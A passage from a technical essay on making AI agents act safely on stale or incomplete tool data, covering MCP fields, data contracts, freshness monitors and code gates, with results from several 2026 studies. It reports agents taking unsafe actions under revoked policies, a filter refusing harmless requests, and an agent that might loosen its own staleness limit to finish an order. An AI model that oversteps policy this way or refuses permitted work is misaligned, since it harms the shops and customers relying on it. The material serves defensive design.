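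Text alone has a different weakness, which is that agents can misread it. Datalayer's *Results* describes a tool for computing notebooks that used to return a table as plain text, which agents split into columns. When the columns moved, agents read the wrong one without any error. Named fields prevent this, at least in clients that pass them on.

### Whether to standardize more fields

A standard as-of field would let a client treat every tool alike, for instance by adding the time to the text the model sees. At present, a harness has to handle "as_of" from one tool and "snapshot_time" from another. Adding a standard field needn't break older software because, as McCaffrey notes, MCP results may contain extra fields, and clients ignore those they don't recognize. However, the July changelog adds no field for how complete the data is, where it came from or how much confidence to place in it.

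A standard field would help the model only if clients passed it on. According to Beno, MCP's core maintainers in May 2026 deferred SEP-2200, a proposal to clarify which parts of a tool result the model should see. A misplaced field would also be slow to remove, since MCP now keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months.

The same field name can mean different things, as "lastModified" does, so a standard would have to specify which event an as-of time refers to.

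Making a field compulsory creates another problem, because software will fill it in when developers don't. The Python library sends "ttlMs: 0" and "private" unless a developer sets other values. A client can't tell whether the developer chose zero or never considered it, but the default is safe because it leads at worst to an extra fetch. A compulsory completeness field would need "unknown" as its default, because if the default were "exhaustive", every server whose developer overlooked the field would report that its records had no gaps.

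## Data contracts and checks that act on metadata

A protocol can carry a field called "as_of" without defining which event it dates. The team that runs the stock service can specify the event in a data contract, a producer's written promise about its data. The contract states what each field means, its units, how often the data change, what they cover and who is responsible for them. Code can then check each result against the contract and stop an agent from acting on a result that breaks it.

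### A contract for the stock lookup

Bitol's *Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)* (2025) is an open format for data contracts. Its sections include the schema, data quality, service levels, the team, support contacts and pricing. Contracts are written in YAML, a text format that people and programs can both read. A published schema for the format lets an editor check a contract's structure, but not whether the data meet the contract. Bitol, a Linux Foundation project, intends its standards to help people, applications and AI agents interpret data in the same way.

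A contract for the stock lookup could look like this, with simplified field names that don't follow the standard exactly:

```yaml
name: stock_by_warehouse
version: 2.1
owner: warehouse systems team
fields:
  warehouse: name of one warehouse
  product: catalogue code, such as KT-40
  units: single items on the shelf, minus reservations
  as_of: UTC time when the row last matched the live database
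coverage: one row per product for Glasgow and Perth, including zeros
freshness:
  warn_after: 10 minutes
  error_after: 60 minutes
quality:
  - units is a whole number, zero or more
  - every warehouse is on the list of those serving Scotland
```

Without the definition of "units", 37 could mean 37 boxes of six kettles. Because the coverage line includes zeros, a missing row for Perth indicates a fault rather than zero stock. The last rule would reject the Leeds figure, however fresh it was. This rule resembles a sample that Bitol published with version 3.1.0 of the standard, in which every customer number in a table of orders must also exist in the table of customers.

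### Freshness limits and unusual row counts

Producers sometimes break their promises without noticing. Data observability is the practice of monitoring data for signs of this, usually by tracking four things.

| What the monitor tracks | Fault it could reveal in the stock data |
|---|---|
| Freshness | The morning copy job ran, and no later one did |
| Volume | Perth's rows are missing |
| Schema | Someone renamed "units" to "quantity" |
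| Distribution of values | Perth started counting boxes of six, so its typical figure fell to a sixth |

dbt's *freshness*, a documentation page for a tool that builds and tests database tables, defines two limits. When the newest data are older than "warn_after", the check reports a warning, and when they are older than "error_after", it reports an error. In an example from dbt, the limits are 12 and 24 hours, with a stricter warning limit of 6 hours for a table of orders. A stale table also makes the check end with a nonzero exit code, which another program can use to stop later steps. Under the stock contract, a figure 4 minutes old would pass, one 25 minutes old would produce a warning, and the 06:10 copy, at 470 minutes, would produce an error.

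Such a rule can still miss the old copy. The example takes its times from the column "_etl_loaded_at", which, judging by its name, records when a program loaded each row, not when the data were true. The limit also applies only to the newest data, much as HTTP's Last-Modified header gives only the time of the latest change, so current rows from Glasgow would hide a stopped feed from Perth. The stock rule should use the as-of time and check each warehouse separately.

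A row count can reveal a partial load even when every row is fresh. Suppose the table normally has 5,200 rows, half from each warehouse, and the count has a standard deviation of 12 from load to load. If this morning's load has 2,604 rows, its distance from the usual count is

(2,604 − 5,200) / 12 ≈ −216 standard deviations.

Any sensible limit would flag this. But with a limit of four standard deviations, a load that lost 40 of Perth's rows would pass, because it is only 3.3 standard deviations below the average. The contract allows a stricter check. It requires one row for every product in each warehouse, so code can look for the exact rows that are missing.

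These alerts usually go to the people who maintain the data. An agent that looks up kettles during the fault still receives a number with no warning, unless the stock tool adds the monitor's findings to its result or a program acts on them first.

### What a gate does with an old result

A gate is a check in code that acts on metadata. It can block an action, fetch the data again, relabel the result or escalate the decision to a person. The right response depends on how old the data are, how much age the task can tolerate, and whether the agent is about to read or write. A simple rule for the stock lookup is:

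```text
age = time of use - as_of
(if as_of is missing, treat the result as too old)

if age <= tolerance:
    allow
otherwise:
    fetch again and recalculate the age
    if age <= tolerance:  allow
    else if read:         relabel with the as-of time, then allow
    else if write:        block, and escalate to a person
```

At 14:00, with the copy from 06:10, the rule gives these results:

| Task | Tolerance | Result of fetching again | Outcome |
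|---|---|---|---|
| Report the morning's opening stock | 12 hours | Not needed | Allow |
| Tell a customer how many kettles are left | 1 hour | The service returns the same copy | Relabel as "37 at 06:10, current stock unknown" |
| Reserve 30 kettles | 5 minutes | A figure 1 minute old | Allow the attempt if the new figure covers the order |
| Reserve 30 kettles | 5 minutes | The service returns the same copy | Block and ask a person |

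In the relabelled result, a field name such as "units_at_06_10" is harder to mistake for current stock than "units". For writes, the developer should set the tolerance for stale data in code, because an agent that sets its own could accept day-old data to complete the order.

The rule measures age at the time of use because the customer may take three hours to confirm. Zhang, whose result descriptor records the conditions under which a result holds, recommends strict checks at "commit points", when a system releases a claim, makes an irreversible change or saves something for reuse. An agent comparing several kettles could then read slightly old figures, and the gate would apply only before the agent promised or reserved one.

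### Showing a condition or enforcing it

Zhang argues that each recorded condition needs a gate that acts on it, because "a condition the consumer is free to ignore will be ignored." Zhang offers this as a design principle and doesn't test it. The claim that conditions will be ignored is too strong, since the newest models in the reservation experiment always stopped when a count showed a second match. A gate is still useful because it doesn't depend on which model the shop uses.

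No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare showing agents an as-of time or completeness flag with enforcing that same field in code. Zhi and colleagues tested both visible age labels and a validity check in code, but the two used different information. Several other studies compare telling a model a rule with enforcing it, but they test other kinds of rules.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested fast models that choose an agent's next action from a list without writing any text. In 1,200 generated situations, a model had to apply the first of four rules whose condition held, or take a default action if none did. Each model first answered questions about the relevant facts. The study then compared adding those answers to the prompt with having code apply the rules to them.

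| Model | History only | Its own answers added to the prompt | Code applies the rules to its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Clef | 59.3% | 74.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4% | 76.7% | 96.5% |

The numbers are shares of correct actions. For JEV and Qwen3.8-27B, putting the facts in one place worked almost as well as enforcement. The other two models often had the right facts and still chose the wrong action. Code did so well because the facts and rules fully determined the action, as they do when a gate compares an age with a limit. GPT-6.1, a slower reasoning model, gained almost nothing from seeing its own answers (92.8% to 93.1%). Most of its errors were misreadings that the answers repeated, and code working from misread facts would repeat them too.

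*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) studies memory systems that keep a revoked policy after its replacement arrives. In one scenario, the old policy allowed a software release after one review, and the new one forbade it. The table shows how often nine models took the unsafe action across nine scenarios and two memory systems, with 1,620 trials per condition.

| Defense | Unsafe actions |
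|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Filter on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes revoked records before the model reads them | 0.0% |

The instruction had little chance of working because the models saw only the text of the two policies, not the label marking one as revoked. The experiment therefore shows that a gate can use metadata the model never sees, but it doesn't show how the models would have responded to the label.

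In *τ*²-bench, a benchmark with an airline booking system, agents receive the airline's policy in their prompt, but some tools carry out forbidden changes without an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four gates that read the database before each change and rejected changes that broke a rule. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was nearly the same when the experiment was repeated with new random seeds. The stronger GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that experiment was not repeated. In a retail system whose tools already rejected forbidden changes, gates added little. Each rejection also included a reason, so some of the gain may come from telling the agent about the problem at the right moment, rather than from blocking the change. A test that showed the agent the same reason without blocking the change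 could separate the two effects.

Well-designed information can help even when nothing forces the agent to act on it. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) checked tool results for signs of a fault, such as a negative price, and added a notice that the agent could ignore. Across four models, the share of faulty tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, the notice had no measurable benefit without its list of tools to try next, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. They didn't test a gate on the same tasks, but agents with the notice still failed 230 of 320 runs, so a gate could do better if it had a way to get the right data.

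A freshness cue that gave no next step had less effect in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026). Agents could verify only some of their inherited memories, and showing them which sources had later activity did not measurably redirect their checks to the outdated memory. The test used one memory store and one wording of the cue, so another cue might work better.

### False blocks and wrong contracts

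A freshness gate's low error rate can be misleading, because a gate that blocks everything would never let an old figure through. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines systems where a language model approves changes and some approvals expire before the system uses them. Across five environments, a freshness gate cut the rate of expired approvals from between 3.4% and 24.7% to between 0% and 1.8%. A simpler version reached 0% in all five, but it may have rejected many sound approvals as well. An evaluation therefore also has to count the good actions that the gate stopped.

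Reddy and colleagues found large differences between the four gates in the same system, which an average would have hidden. The gate on cancellations was right in all 161 of its rejections and accounted for almost all of the gain. Another gate had a precision of only 5%, so about 19 in 20 of its rejections were wrong.

What happens after a block also matters. *From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested an assistant that writes investment briefings and must not recommend shares or reveal internal records. The study gave each method the same 120 requests, 30 of them designed to provoke a violation.

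| Method | Violations that reached the reader | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 30 | 120 |
| Code check, with a replacement answer written by code | 0 | 120 |
| Separate filter that can remove text or refuse | 0 | 88 |

Both forms of enforcement stopped every violation, but the filter refused 32 requests, including four harmless ones. These rules concern wording, not data quality, but the stock gate can follow the same approach. When a customer only wants information, it can return "37 at 06:10, current stock unknown" instead of refusing to answer.

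Fixed age limits block some actions unnecessarily when the stakes vary. A six-minute-old stock count of 37 kettles fails a five-minute limit, even if the shop sells five kettles an hour and the customer wants only ten. Fetching the count again usually solves this with one extra call. If the service is down, a better check would compare the order with the stock likely to remain. But that check needs a sales estimate, which someone has to update before a sale weekend.

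Contracts also take work to write and maintain. Panthi and Abdelfattah avoided much of this work by having code infer 15,041 rules from 400 fault-free tasks in under two seconds. The rules flagged 79.6% of that benchmark's hidden faults and wrongly flagged 1.4% of sound results. For faults modelled on real incidents, detection fell to about 46%, and the rules caught only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. Inferred rules can also be wrong. Their method could conclude from three positive examples that a field must always be above zero, so a contract learned while every product was in stock would treat the first sold-out product as a fault.

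A gate enforces a data contract even when the contract is wrong. If Perth starts counting boxes and nobody updates the definition of "units", a value of 37 still passes because it is a whole number above zero. The gate's own logic can also be wrong. An early version of a guard by Shen and colleagues used the order of search results to decide which policy was newer. In one memory system without timestamps, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The corrected guard keeps both policies and reports the conflict when it can't determine which is older.

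A filter on labelled records can also miss decisions based on those records. In a further test, agents that had followed a revoked policy saved their decisions to memory as ordinary, current records. Even with the filter on, later agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs. The memory system's usual process for saving records kept few of these decisions, and the rate was then 8% to 13%. In the stock lookup, a saved note such as "30 kettles available for Friday" therefore needs the as-of time of the figure it is based on, or the gate will treat it as new.

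The developer must also decide what happens if the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the agent's call go ahead, which avoids false blocks but removes the protection without notifying the agent. For a stock enquiry, the harness can do the same and add "checks: not run". For a reservation, it should hold the request until the check works or a person approves it.
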